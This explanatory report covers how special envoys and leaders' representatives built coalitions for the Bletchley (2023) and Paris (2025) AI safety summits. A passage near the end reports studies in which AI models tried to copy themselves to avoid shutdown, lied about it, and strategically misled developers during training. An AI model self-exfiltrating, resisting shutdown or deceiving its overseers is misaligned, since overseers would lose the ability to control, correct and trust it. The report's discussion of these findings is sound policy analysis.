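# Special envoys and prime ministers' representatives in building international coalitions on AI safety

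## What is a special envoy, and why would a government appoint one for AI safety?

A special envoy is someone appointed by a head of government or a minister to pursue one issue abroad, outside the normal chain of ambassadors and usually for a limited time. Governments have used envoys for wars, hostages, human rights and climate change. Since 2023 a few have also used them for AI safety, which means preventing serious harm from AI, whether through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. An AI safety envoy's job is to help build a coalition, which is a group of governments, sometimes with companies and scientists, that agrees on a common statement, commitment or piece of work.

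Special envoys are older than embassies. European rulers dealt with one another mainly through one-off missions until Italian states began to keep resident ambassadors abroad in the fifteenth century. The United States has used temporary envoys since 1789, when George Washington named Gouverneur Morris as a private agent to normalize relations with Britain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *State Department Special Envoy, Representative, and Coordinator Positions* (2017). Governments continued to appoint special envoys after they had embassies. *Adapting Dynamically to Change in Diplomacy* (2018) draws on nearly 650 envoys over 25 years, some assigned to a region and others to a theme.

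### Titles, and four features that separate them

In international law, the 1969 Convention on Special Missions defines a special mission narrowly, as a temporary mission that one state sends to another, with the receiving state's consent, to deal with specific questions or perform a specific task (United Nations, 1985). That fits a negotiator who travels between two capitals, but an envoy on AI has to deal with dozens of governments at once, and also with companies, which the definition does not cover.

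National usage is looser still. When a member of the House of Lords asked the British government to define "envoy" and "Czar", it replied in one sentence that the words reflect "the status and level of responsibility of certain individuals" (Hansard, 2000). An Irish diplomat who looked into British envoys for Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs (2021) found sitting and former members of parliament, serving and retired diplomats, and a retiring health official who worked on resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs. Most spoke for the foreign secretary and some for the prime minister.

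Four features describe a post better than its title does. One is the principal, the leader or minister whom the envoy speaks for and who can dismiss the envoy. The others are how long the post lasts, what its mandate (the written or announced task) covers, and its staff and funding. The table uses these features to compare the posts that people most often confuse.

| Post | Principal | Length | Mandate | Staff and money |
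|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special envoy | A leader or a minister | Usually limited, at the principal's will | One issue or region, abroad | Anything from one or two aides to a large office |
| Prime minister's representative (UK, 2023) | The prime minister | The run-up to one summit | Preparing the AI Safety Summit with governments, companies and experts | Not announced |
| Sherpa | A head of state or government | As long as the leader keeps them in the role | A summit's agenda and text, on every subject the leaders discuss | Deputies and a ministry department |
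| Ambassador-at-large (US) | The president, usually through the secretary of state | Open-ended; some posts rest on a statute | One narrow subject, worldwide | An office in the State Department |
| Policy "czar" or "tsar" (UK) | The minister who chose them | Usually under 18 months | Advice, a review or a public campaign, mostly at home | Civil servants on loan; usually no pay |
| Minister | The prime minister | No fixed end | A whole policy area, with power to decide | A department and its budget |

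In *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced* (2023), Rishi Sunak's government introduced Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, a former official, as the prime minister's representatives. Black had been a sherpa, the official who negotiates a summit's agenda and text for a leader beforehand. In France the president's diplomatic adviser traditionally does this for the G7, the yearly meeting of seven industrialised democracies, and for the larger G20. According to the French foreign ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025), a director-general acts as the sherpa's deputy and a department prepares the meetings.

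An American ambassador-at-large does much the same work as a special envoy but has a firmer legal basis, because the Senate must confirm the appointment. In 2017, when the Congressional Research Service compared the two, no general rule required the Senate to confirm special envoys, and critics suspected presidents of using the title to avoid confirmation. Congress has since widened the confirmation requirement.

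British tsars are advisers whom ministers choose personally. An LSE article counted more than 260 of them from May 1997 onwards and attributed their influence to direct access to ministers. The nearest thing to a rulebook is the UK government's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026). It says that appointees hold public office but are not civil servants and cannot exercise executive authority. The minister can end the appointment at any time, and a senior civil servant holds the budget and manages any staff. Ministers may make these appointments to have someone represent the government in public, so they could appoint an envoy this way. In August 2023, the government did not say whether it had appointed Clifford and Black in this way, although it had already published a shorter policy, *Direct appointments* (2022).

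An envoy with "presidential" in the title does not necessarily report to the president. The United States had two "special presidential envoys" in 2017, one for the coalition against Islamic State and one for hostages, and the Congressional Research Service lists both as reporting to the secretary of state. The special envoy for Holocaust issues reported to a deputy assistant secretary, several levels lower. That post had existed since 1999, so envoy posts are not always temporary either.

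A technology minister who spends a month flying between capitals to win support for one declaration on AI is doing an envoy's work, but isn't an envoy, because the minister can commit the government on the spot, answers to parliament for the result and has a department with a budget. People who hold two posts at once are harder to classify. Varun Chandra became the British prime minister's special envoy to the United States on trade and investment in January 2026 and stayed on as the prime minister's chief business adviser. According to the UK government's *Varun Chandra appointed as PM's Special Envoy to the United States* (2026), Chandra advises on trade negotiations under the business secretary, who remains the responsible Cabinet minister. As envoy, he therefore works for both the prime minister and the business secretary, and a foreign official might reasonably wonder who has the final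 say.

The other case is an "envoy" who only advises at home. Britain has people who do this work under more accurate titles. Jade Leung reports to the prime minister and the technology secretary as the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*. The two volunteers in the UK government's *AI Champions* (2026), who promote AI in financial services, have a named minister and a term from January to September 2026. Leung and the champions otherwise resemble envoys, but they are not envoys because their mandates include no task abroad. Some real posts combine domestic and foreign work. The first duty in the terms of reference for the UK government's *UK Envoy for Complex Consular Detentions* (2026) is to challenge the government's own strategy and argue inside government for the interests of Britons detained overseas.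 The European Commission wanted the European Union's envoy for industrial AI both to represent it abroad and to promote industry at home, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission chief eyes new AI envoy* (2026).

### What building a coalition consists of

The host first chooses whom to invite. In the G7, the country holding the yearly presidency decides which outsiders come. The French foreign ministry lists Chile, Rwanda and Burkina Faso among France's guests in 2019, and Saudi Arabia and Ukraine among Canada's in 2025. On AI, the main choice is between a like-minded group of allies with shared security ties and a wider group that includes rivals. Inviting China may annoy the United States, and only the leader can decide to take that risk, so an envoy without direct access to the leader is of little use at this stage.

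Next, somebody has to ask officials in each capital what they could accept and what would keep them away. An envoy can do this in person in the few capitals that matter most, and embassies can cover the rest, provided that the two share what they learn. Under the terms of reference for the UK government's *UK Special Representative for Climate* (2026), the representative must report back on every engagement so that departments can follow up. This is important because drafters can't use a foreign minister's informal promise if they never hear of it.

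The host's staff handle the drafting: they write a first text, circulate it, collect objections and keep track of versions. France planned almost 60 working groups for its G7 presidency in 2026, and according to the International Business Times' *G20 Sherpas*, India's G20 presidency involved more than 200 meetings in around 60 cities. A short declaration on AI takes far less work, but it is the same kind of work, and one person cannot do it alone.

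The delegations then trade changes. One government will drop its objection to a paragraph if another lets a favourite phrase stand, and a third wants a word softened before it can present the text at home. Sherpas do most of this bargaining before a G7 summit, according to the Global Summitry Project's *G7 Overview*. E&E News' *Meet Trump's G-20 'Sherpa'* describes the American negotiator Everett Eissenstat spending several days on a single communiqué, trying to please the president without alienating everyone else. A negotiator needs staff who can explain what each change would mean, and access to the leader to find out which concessions are possible.

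An envoy's access to their own leader matters most when securing signatures. Declarations at AI summits are not legally binding, so a reluctant government loses little by staying out, and sometimes only a call from one leader to another will persuade it. The envoy has to know which call to ask for and when. Finally, someone has to arrange the next meeting. Unlike the G7, whose presidency rotates among its members each year, the AI summits began without a rota or a secretariat, so each host has had to find a successor and hand over the files.

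The best account of why an envoy's access to the leader matters comes from conflict diplomacy. For *Using Special Envoys in High-Stakes Conflict Diplomacy*, Lyman and Beecroft (2014) interviewed more than twenty current and former envoys and other officials, most of them American. They concluded that foreign governments look for signs that an envoy can reach the president and speak for him or her. In one case, a secretary of state took a new envoy to meet a foreign minister, then invited the minister into another room and left the envoy outside. The envoy never gained credibility with that government. Princeton Lyman had been an envoy to Sudan, and people who have held such posts may overrate them. But the finding should apply to any subject, because a government that can talk to a leader directly has no reason to spend time on an envoy who can't.

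### Why AI is awkward for ordinary diplomacy

According to the Wilson Center's *Special Envoys, Silos and Coherent International Policy*, American leaders tend to name a special representative when a crisis or negotiation involves several countries and many agencies and takes more time and travel than the State Department's normal structure can supply. AI safety fits that description, but so do issues such as fisheries. Three further difficulties are more specific to AI.

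Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, comes mostly from a few American firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Chinese firms, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Unlike most governments, these firms know what their unreleased models can do. Ambassadors usually deal with officials, who may know no more than they do, so it is useful to appoint someone whom the heads of AI companies already know. In 2023 the UK government asked its representatives to rally "leading AI nations, companies and experts", and noted that Clifford was one of very few people from the private sector to take on such a diplomatic role.

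The United States and China lead AI development, and they are rivals. A coalition without China leaves out a large share of frontier development, while one that includes China may lose allies or agree only on statements that nobody could oppose. An envoy can sometimes help by keeping one subject separate from the rest of a bad relationship. Lyman and Beecroft describe how Howard Jeter, an American envoy, dealt with Nigeria's dictator Sani Abacha, who had almost stopped speaking to the resident American ambassador. By mutual consent, Jeter discussed only the regional peace processes and left every bilateral quarrel aside, and he got agreement to Nigerian peacekeepers for Liberia and Sierra Leone. This approach fits AI less well, because American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China are themselves a dispute about AI, which no envoy can set aside. An envoy from a third country has more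 room to negotiate but less leverage. Britain, which ranked itself third in AI behind the United States and China when it announced its summit, could persuade other governments but not compel them.

AI models also change faster than governments make treaties. Companies replace their leading models within months, whereas the Convention on Special Missions, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1969, did not come into force until June 1985. A leader can name an envoy in a day, without a new law or agency. Britain opened its summit less than twelve weeks after naming its representatives. But a temporary envoy may have left by the time a new generation of models arrives and someone needs to revisit a statement that governments negotiated with the previous one in mind.

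Governments have so far held four main summits on AI safety. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea and the United Kingdom held the second in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. France hosted the third in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026.

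## What did the British prime minister's representatives do before the 2023 Bletchley summit?

Rishi Sunak announced in June 2023 that Britain would host a summit on AI safety that autumn. When his government appointed Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black as his representatives on 10 August, it had not yet named a date or published a guest list. Before delegates met at Bletchley Park, the two representatives and a team of civil servants had to find out what other governments and AI companies would accept.

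### An investor and a diplomat

The government asked both men to make sure the summit led to a shared approach to reducing the risks of AI. Their careers had been very different. Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, a firm that helps people found technology companies and invests in them. Much of that work was in AI, so he had a commercial interest in the field. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, and the UK government said he would keep that role separate from the new one.

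Black was less of an outsider than his academic post at Oxford suggested. He had been a deputy national security adviser and sherpa for the G7 and the G20. He was on leave from the civil service to hold a fellowship, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), the transcript of a hearing with Clifford six days after the summit.

In *Matt Clifford*, a March 2024 interview for ChinaTalk, Clifford told Schneider that he had arrived with a narrow view of what Britain wanted on AI and what it could trade to get it. He then found that AI was a small part of what the big technology companies were discussing with Britain, and several disliked the online safety bill that Parliament was then passing. Other governments also had to consider their whole relationship with Britain. Clifford said a crash course in how officials make decisions would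 have helped him. A former sherpa already knows this, which is a good argument for appointing one alongside an outsider.

Clifford dealt with governments as well as companies, so the work was not neatly divided between him and Black. He travelled to Beijing with other members of the summit team and told MPs that he had done a lot of work with the Chinese government. He also did much of the public explaining, in press interviews, in a question-and-answer session on X and finally in Parliament. His account is detailed, but he was describing his own work and had reason to present it well.

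### Ten weeks in the technology department

In August, Clifford offered only general aims, telling Sandle and Coulter (2023), in *Britain appoints tech expert and diplomat to spearhead AI summit*, that he wanted "really crunchy discussions" leading to a shared understanding of the risks, and that Britain was not asking every country to copy its approach. City A.M.'s *Sunak's global AI safety summit plans 'vague' despite provisional autumn date* reported complaints from officials of four countries who wanted more definite plans. One called the provisional date of early November "pretty vague". The government replied that discussions were well under way and that Clifford and Black would lead the negotiations.

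Clifford joined the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology around the end of August, ten weeks before he spoke to MPs. Formal talks began in the first week of September. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, launched them, and the two representatives started discussions with governments and some of the leading AI companies. On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the summit:

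- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act
- a process for continuing to work together internationally
- measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer
- areas for joint research, including ways to evaluate what models can do
- a showcase of how safe AI could do good around the world

The list gave embassies something to report home eight weeks before the summit. It was also so broad that almost any agreement would have satisfied it.

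Three weeks later, the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* narrowed the subject to misuse of AI, such as for help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control. It acknowledged that AI could also spread misinformation, discriminate and automate jobs on a large scale, but said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with these harms. The government planned for only about 100 participants, to keep the discussion focused. To hear from more people, it arranged four events in October with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the trade association techUK and the Royal Society.

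Clifford told MPs that the British negotiators spoke to the White House and the US Department of Commerce weekly at first, then daily as the summit approached. They also spent a lot of time with the European Commission. Separate talks with the companies had started over the summer, when three leading developers promised to give a British government taskforce access to their models. Turning those promises into contracts was slow because each contract had to protect both the company's trade secrets and national security.

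The two representatives were the most visible part of an operation that already included ministers, officials and researchers, and neither could have done this work without the department's staff. The taskforce prepared a demonstration of its early research to open each of the summit's roundtables, and Clifford told MPs he was immediately struck by how much AI talent the department had.

Even so, senior guests confirmed late. A sherpa can agree a text with another leader's staff weeks in advance without knowing who will attend. Kamala Harris, the American vice president, confirmed only on 26 October, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had still not done so that day (Institute for Government, 2023).

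### A wide track with China and a narrow one without

The main design choice was to hold two kinds of conversation at one summit. Every government present, including China's, would discuss the risks of frontier AI and agree on a general text. A smaller group of allies would meet the companies separately to agree on how governments could test new models before release. Clifford told Schneider that the organisers had said from the start that they expected the global layer to be thin, and he described the Western layer as "quite thick and getting thicker".

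Ministers had to defend the invitation to China in public. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, confirmed it in September, during a row over alleged spying in the House of Commons. He argued, in remarks quoted by HuffPost UK, that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI while excluding a leading AI nation, and ministers used the same words in a written answer published by UK Parliament. According to Clifford, the government settled on this position early. But China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, said Britain had at first suggested inviting only like-minded governments and had then backed away from the idea.

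Before the summit, GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* collected the views of a group of experts, not all of whom thought China should attend. China's presence might put off other participants, increase disagreement and make some topics hard to discuss freely. Smaller side meetings could ease these problems, and the British organisers in effect put such a meeting on the official programme.

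In Beijing, Clifford found the Chinese side more willing than he had expected, comparing the talks to "pushing on an open door". Officials were keen for Chinese academics and companies to attend the summit as well. At the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, he saw a presentation on AI models that copy themselves without human help and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, much the same risks that Western safety researchers discussed. This probably made the declaration easier to draft, since nobody had to persuade the Chinese delegation to include them.

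The table shows how the organisers arranged the two days.

| Session | Who took part | China | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November: plenary and roundtables | 28 countries and the EU, with companies, academics and civil society groups | Yes | Bletchley Declaration |
| 2 November: ministers' track, chaired by Donelan | Governments only | Yes | Scientific report under Yoshua Bengio |
| 2 November: leaders' track, chaired by Sunak | Ten countries and the EU, with nine AI companies | No | Plan for testing models before release |

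At the hearing on 8 November, the Conservative MP Aaron Bell asked why China had not signed up to the testing plan. Clifford answered that there had been no disagreement, because the organisers had never meant to include China in that session. He gave jurisdiction and security as the reasons. Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China, he said, and Western ones did not serve customers inside it, so the two governments would be testing different companies' products. The tests would also be "quite intrusive", and Britain wanted to agree on them with countries that shared its values and had a long record of security co-operation with it. Clifford also believed, though he said he was no expert, that China already regulated its own models more strictly than any Western country did.

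The security argument is stronger than the jurisdictional one. Clifford told the same MPs that governments needed to test models themselves because companies did not know enough about the most serious cyber and biological threats. Testers would therefore draw on secret knowledge, which Britain would be unlikely to share with a government that its security services regarded as a threat. The jurisdictional argument depended on two markets staying separate, and Bell pointed out that this could change. It also did not apply to open-source models, which anyone in any country can download and run. Clifford listed open source among the hardest issues at the summit.

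Clifford's claim that the organisers had planned the split is credible. On 1 November, before the leaders' session, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, said publicly that it might not be appropriate for China to join some meetings of like-minded countries. But Britain explained the arrangement badly. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Britain's list of "like-minded" participants for the second day left out China, that the Chinese vice minister Wu Zhaohui was missing from the group photograph, and that officials declined to say why. China then announced that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting that day. For most of a week, outsiders could reasonably think that China had refused to sign something.

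### What governments and companies agreed

On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and New Zealand joined almost a year later. Their definition of frontier AI included both general-purpose models and some narrower systems that could cause harm. The signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said that companies developing unusually powerful models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including for testing.

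The governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies in response, which could differ between countries. They set no deadlines and no limits on what developers could build. Clifford acknowledged to MPs that the negotiators had kept the text "relatively high-level" so that everyone could sign. He still considered the definition of frontier AI an achievement, because governments had disagreed about it before the talks.

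Ministers from all 28 countries, including China, backed a "State of the Science" report on the second day. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, agreed to chair it. Each government would nominate experts, mostly academics without large commercial interests, and a small secretariat in the British technology department would assemble the text. The report would summarise existing research without recommending policies. Clifford cautiously compared it to the work of the UN's climate panel, and said that it let all the countries take part as equals, whether or not they had AI companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) hoped that the panel would be the first step towards a permanent organisation. Bengio's group later published what became the International AI Safety Report.

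The third agreement came from the leaders' track. Seven of the nine companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The organisers added Mistral, a French developer of open-source models, and Elon Musk's xAI. Britain's official list has ten names because it counts Google and Google DeepMind separately. The government side consisted of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union.

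Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called the result a landmark agreement to test new models before their release, and pointed out that until then only the companies had tested them. The published text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is more cautious. In it the governments plan to invest in testing, "depending on their circumstances", to work towards shared methods and to share results where they can do so safely. It does not commit any named company to give anyone access to a named model. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), a British account of the discussions, comes closest to this, and reports that the companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. Clifford read the agreement as a promise of access for tests of extreme national security risks. He added that Britain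 wanted to test models in the form the public would use, and was not asking for their weights, the numerical settings that would allow someone else to run them.

The last agreement was to meet again, in South Korea and then in France. Clifford admitted that it might sound facetious to call this an achievement, but he thought it mattered because companies would release more powerful models in 2024 and governments would have fixed dates for checking what had become of their promises. He called holding the Korean summit only six months later "a bit of a coup". Britain had offered the two hosts a summit on AI safety, and they had accepted on that basis, but they could choose the agenda.

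Clifford told MPs that none of this was binding. The declaration was a communiqué, "not a treaty". He said the companies in the testing agreement could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", although he believed they had entered into it in good faith.

Delegates also discussed much stronger measures and left them for later summits. According to the Chair's Summary, several participants wanted governments to eventually turn the voluntary commitments into law. Others suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it, or that governments should start testing models during training. The summary does not record who proposed or opposed these ideas, and Clifford declined to tell MPs who had argued for what. He did name three subjects that had been hardest to agree on: open-source models, whether bias and unequal economic effects count as safety problems,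 and what countries that use AI but don't build it should gain from the process.

### Critics and the organisers' replies

On the day of the appointments, the law firm Akin asked in its *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) who inside the British government was in charge and what the summit was supposed to deliver. The government never gave one clear answer to the first question. Sunak was the principal, Donelan's department employed the staff, and Clifford and Black negotiated. This worked in practice because Sunak and Donelan both gave the summit a lot of their time, but an embassy in August could not have known whether to ring Downing Street, the department or the two representatives.

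Another complaint was that Britain was repeating work done elsewhere. The G7 had started a process on advanced AI in May 2023, under Japan's presidency. *How China and the UK are Seeking to Shape the Global AI Discourse*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, called the summit arguably a duplication. Emran Mian, the senior official who appeared before MPs with Clifford, replied that the same civil servants had worked on both. Unlike the G7, the summit also included China.

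The guest list caused more anger. Byline Times (2023) reported in late October that the department would not release it because, it said, governments do not normally confirm who is attending such summits. PoliticsHome's *Labour "Left In The Dark" On Global AI Safety Summit* reported that the opposition Labour party's technology spokeswoman also accused the government of failing to keep her party informed. The UK government (2023) added a list of confirmed attendees to its website by 31 October, the day before the summit, when it was too late for anyone to ask for a place. About 150 people attended, 50% more than the government had planned.

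On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, Amnesty International and Mozilla, sent Sunak an open letter. According to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), one of their two main complaints was that the government had left out the workers and communities AI already affected while giving a prominent place to the companies that built it. The other was that the government had concentrated on remote catastrophes when people were already losing jobs because of an algorithm or being refused loans because of where they lived.

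Mian told MPs that the press had greatly exaggerated the opposition between groups worried about present harms and groups worried about future ones, and that the department had invited both. Clifford said that one roundtable had opened with a taskforce demonstration of bias, in which a model gave less ambitious advice when the wording of a question suggested that the person asking was working class. He also rejected the division into long-term and short-term risks, because he expected much more powerful models within a year.

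These replies answer criticism of the agenda better than criticism of the guest list. Bias was on the programme and in the declaration, so the organisers did not ignore it, but they had announced in September that other bodies should take the lead on it. Neither witness explained why trade unions had such a small place. The narrow agenda probably had a diplomatic advantage, because governments that disagree about surveillance, free speech and workers' rights can still agree that nobody should use AI to build a biological weapon.

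Some critics thought the companies were shaping the rules for their own benefit. Clifford replied that the approach placed the burden on the largest developers and spared small businesses, and that anyone building "something unusually powerful" should face unusual scrutiny. His reply describes the testing plan fairly but does not quite answer the objection, because the largest developers were also present when governments decided how much scrutiny to ask for.

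Sunak's invitation to China met opposition in his own party. Liz Truss, his predecessor, wrote to ask him to withdraw it and work with allies instead. Sunak answered that no AI strategy could be serious without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers (Chatham House, *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda*, 2023). Two days before the summit, Chatham House still thought China might withdraw. The United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China in mid-October, a bad time for the British negotiators.

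China attended the summit and signed its agreement. In his closing speech, Sunak said that those who had opposed inviting China and those who had thought an agreement impossible were both wrong. Experts disagreed about how much China's signature meant. In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security said it would be a mistake to think the United States and China were coming together, since the United States had "declared something close to economic war" over AI chips. Robert Trager of Oxford University replied that rivals can co-operate on one danger without becoming friends, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they agreed in 1968 to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. A year after the summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged the invitation politically difficult but correct.

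Clifford told Schneider that in late 2023 China felt well behind in AI and so had a reason to talk. A few months later, he said, its confidence had recovered so much that he was not sure the same text would have been possible. Clifford was guessing at Chinese motives, but if he was right, moving quickly helped the organisers more than a longer preparation would have.

The most common objection after the summit was that the declaration had little substance. The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* dismissed the result as a jumble of platitudes. But Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, wrote for the Institute for Government that the whole package, although narrow in its aims, would have seemed at the upper end of plausible outcomes two weeks earlier. Clifford similarly told MPs that in the summer the organisers would probably have been content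 just to put AI safety on the international agenda.

Schneider suggested to Clifford that Bletchley had been the easy case, because governments only had to agree that a new technology was important, and that his successors would have to negotiate limits. Clifford thought that was fair. His appointment had ended long before that conversation, on 10 November 2023, eight days after the summit closed. Officials had not yet decided at that point who would lead Britain's work on the next summits. At the end of his evidence to MPs, Clifford said he had to catch a Eurostar train to hand over to the French negotiating team.

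## What did the French president's envoy do for the 2025 Paris summit?

Anne Bouverot became Emmanuel Macron's special envoy in March 2024, according to The Org's *Anne Bouverot*, four months after Clifford took the train to brief the French team. One of Macron's aides had phoned to offer her the unpaid post while she was finishing a report on French AI policy. She had almost a year to prepare the AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, far longer than Clifford and Black had for Bletchley.

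### An envoy for one event

According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), the record of a parliamentary hearing five days before the summit, Bouverot was the president's special envoy for organising that one event. She had a doctorate in AI, and in the early 2010s she had run the GSMA, the global association of mobile phone operators, a job she regarded as partly diplomatic. She therefore had some of the combined technical and diplomatic experience for which Britain had needed two people, although she had negotiated for an industry rather than for a state, as Black had.

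She had also just co-chaired the French government's commission on AI, whose report set out how France could become a leading country in the field. She said on the Washington AI Network's podcast (2024) that France had volunteered to host the summit as a result of this report and of Bletchley. That cannot fully explain the decision, because France had agreed to host four months before she delivered the report. But she clearly saw the two jobs as connected, and she promoted the national industrial plan while preparing the international meeting. At the hearing, the left-wing deputy Sophia Chikirou asked twice what had become of the report's 25 recommendations. Bouverot answered that the government had already taken up some of them, and that she hoped to see others carried out at the summit and afterwards.

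A general secretariat did the administrative work. The French Ministry of the Economy lent it a part-time budget and finance adviser from 22 July, under the *Arrêté du 18 juillet 2024 portant désignation du conseiller budgétaire et financier* (2024). In that order, the event is still a summit on the "sécurité" of AI, which means both safety and security. The day after an official signed the order, Bouverot was in Washington telling an American audience about the AI Action Summit.

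The envoy called this stage "the consultative phase". She was in Washington to meet the American government, after visiting Germany the week before and the United Nations the previous day, where she met representatives of Nigeria, South Korea, the Netherlands and India, among others. On each trip she also invited company heads, investors, academics and leaders of civil society groups, and she asked trade unions how they were dealing with AI at work.

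Preparation took so long, however, that governments changed while it was under way. In July 2024 Bouverot said she did not know who would win the American election, and the administration she was consulting had left office by the time the summit opened. In mid-December, at the French foreign ministry, she met a South Korean official who was eager for his country to attend. Days earlier, South Korea's president had declared martial law and parliament had impeached him, so neither of them knew who would represent the country. A no-confidence vote had also removed France's prime minister, Michel Barnier, earlier that month, but Bouverot could carry on because she answered to the president.

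Other people led much of the detailed work. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes a working group chaired by Singh, an official from India's technology ministry, and Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs. The group had members from 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups, and it met for seven months. The members mapped the subjects that AI governance should cover, from technical standards and safety to military use and the survival of minority languages. They also reviewed what international bodies were already doing, but did not publish the review because each body had described its own work and the rapporteurs had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to check it. They reached no conclusion on how to make different countries' standards and policies compatible.

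The public-interest theme had its own envoy, Martin Tisné, who ran the AI Collaborative, part of the philanthropy of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar (Kahn, 2025, *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*). Bouverot's job was therefore closer to running a programme than to negotiating a text, and quite a few people share responsibility for any success or failure in Paris.

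### Safety as one theme of five

The Bletchley summit had focused on misuse of frontier AI and loss of control. The French organisers chose five themes and ran their sessions in parallel, so no delegate could follow all of them.

| Theme | Aim | Outcome in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Public-interest AI | Give more countries access to data, computing power and training | Current AI, a foundation with $400 million |
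| Future of work | Share examples of retraining and of talks with unions | Plan for a network of observatories on jobs |
| Innovation and culture | Bring start-ups, investors and artists together | €109 billion of private investment announced for France |
| Trust in AI, including safety | Take stock of earlier commitments and of testing | Three sentences in the final statement |
| Global governance | Find gaps and overlaps in existing work | A map of subjects and an unpublished review |

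Bouverot gave several reasons for the change. She told the Washington AI Network that the word "safety" tends to make people concentrate on risks, which keeps them from "being on the front foot". After two summits, the organisers also wanted to prove that governments were "not just meeting to meet". Representatives of countries and civil society groups kept telling her that people in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia wanted a part in AI. She also thought discussing frontier models would mean little to most citizens.

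Her economic reason was more national. She told the Assemblée nationale that the summit was meant to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. France's best-known developer, Mistral, was trying to catch up with American rivals, and both the company and the French government had lobbied for softer rules in the European Union's AI Act. As host, France therefore had a reason to prefer discussing AI's opportunities over its dangers.

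Bouverot wanted no further voluntary commitments on safety. She agreed with the podcast's host that nobody checks voluntary promises, and argued for technical standards and public reporting of how well each company met them. She accepted that governments would keep national security tests secret, but wanted other test results published on open leaderboards. This was a sensible programme. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies had promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, warned before Paris that commitments without follow-up might be "just empty words". He also wanted more Chinese companies to sign, since only one, Zhipu, had done so.

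But her argument supported checking the promises in public, and the summit was an obvious place to do it. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, many of the companies had by then complied with the Seoul commitments, yet they used the event to show new products and none of them presented its safety framework.

The organisers left the risk of AI escaping human control off the agenda. Shortly before the summit, Bouverot said there was "no evidence of that risk today" and described the time of the Bletchley summit as "a bit of a science fiction moment". The claim was already hard to defend. In December 2024, Apollo Research had reported that leading models tried to copy themselves to another server when threatened with shutdown in a fictional scenario, and sometimes lied about it afterwards. That month, a test by Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood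 Research also showed a version of Anthropic's model Claude strategically misleading its developers during training.

Her own government had been less dismissive. In a memo before the summit, the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs wrote that trust in AI raised questions of safety and security, including how to anticipate "the most extreme" risks, and called for an ambitious international response.

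### Objections and support

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, said that people concerned about safety thought France had downgraded the issue. To him, this looked like a signal to companies that France would not over-regulate them or place any obligations on them. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, thought France was turning a safety summit into "a French industry fair". The programme did include a business day at Station F, a large start-up centre in Paris.

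Yoshua Bengio objected to less of the programme. He said he fully supported the organisers' wish to spread the benefits of AI to poorer countries, but he disagreed with them about what to do when scientists are divided. Bouverot wanted to work "from the level of scientific consensus", whatever that level was. Bengio, whose International AI Safety Report had come out in January 2025, answered that some possible harms are so severe that governments should take precautions before scientists agree, as they have done on human cloning. Bengio's rule seems better for loss of control, since a government that waits for consensus may get it only after an accident. His argument is a much weaker objection to the other four themes, which a summit could have covered along with loss of control.

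Several researchers welcomed the broader agenda. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who had been at the Bletchley summit, called that summit's focus on existential risk "really problematic". Margaret Mitchell, chief AI ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said that talk of existential harm had drowned out other concerns and gave policymakers little they could act on. Unions and charities had made much the same complaint when they wrote to Sunak in 2023. Bouverot's programme, which included sessions on work and the environment, addressed it better than Britain had.

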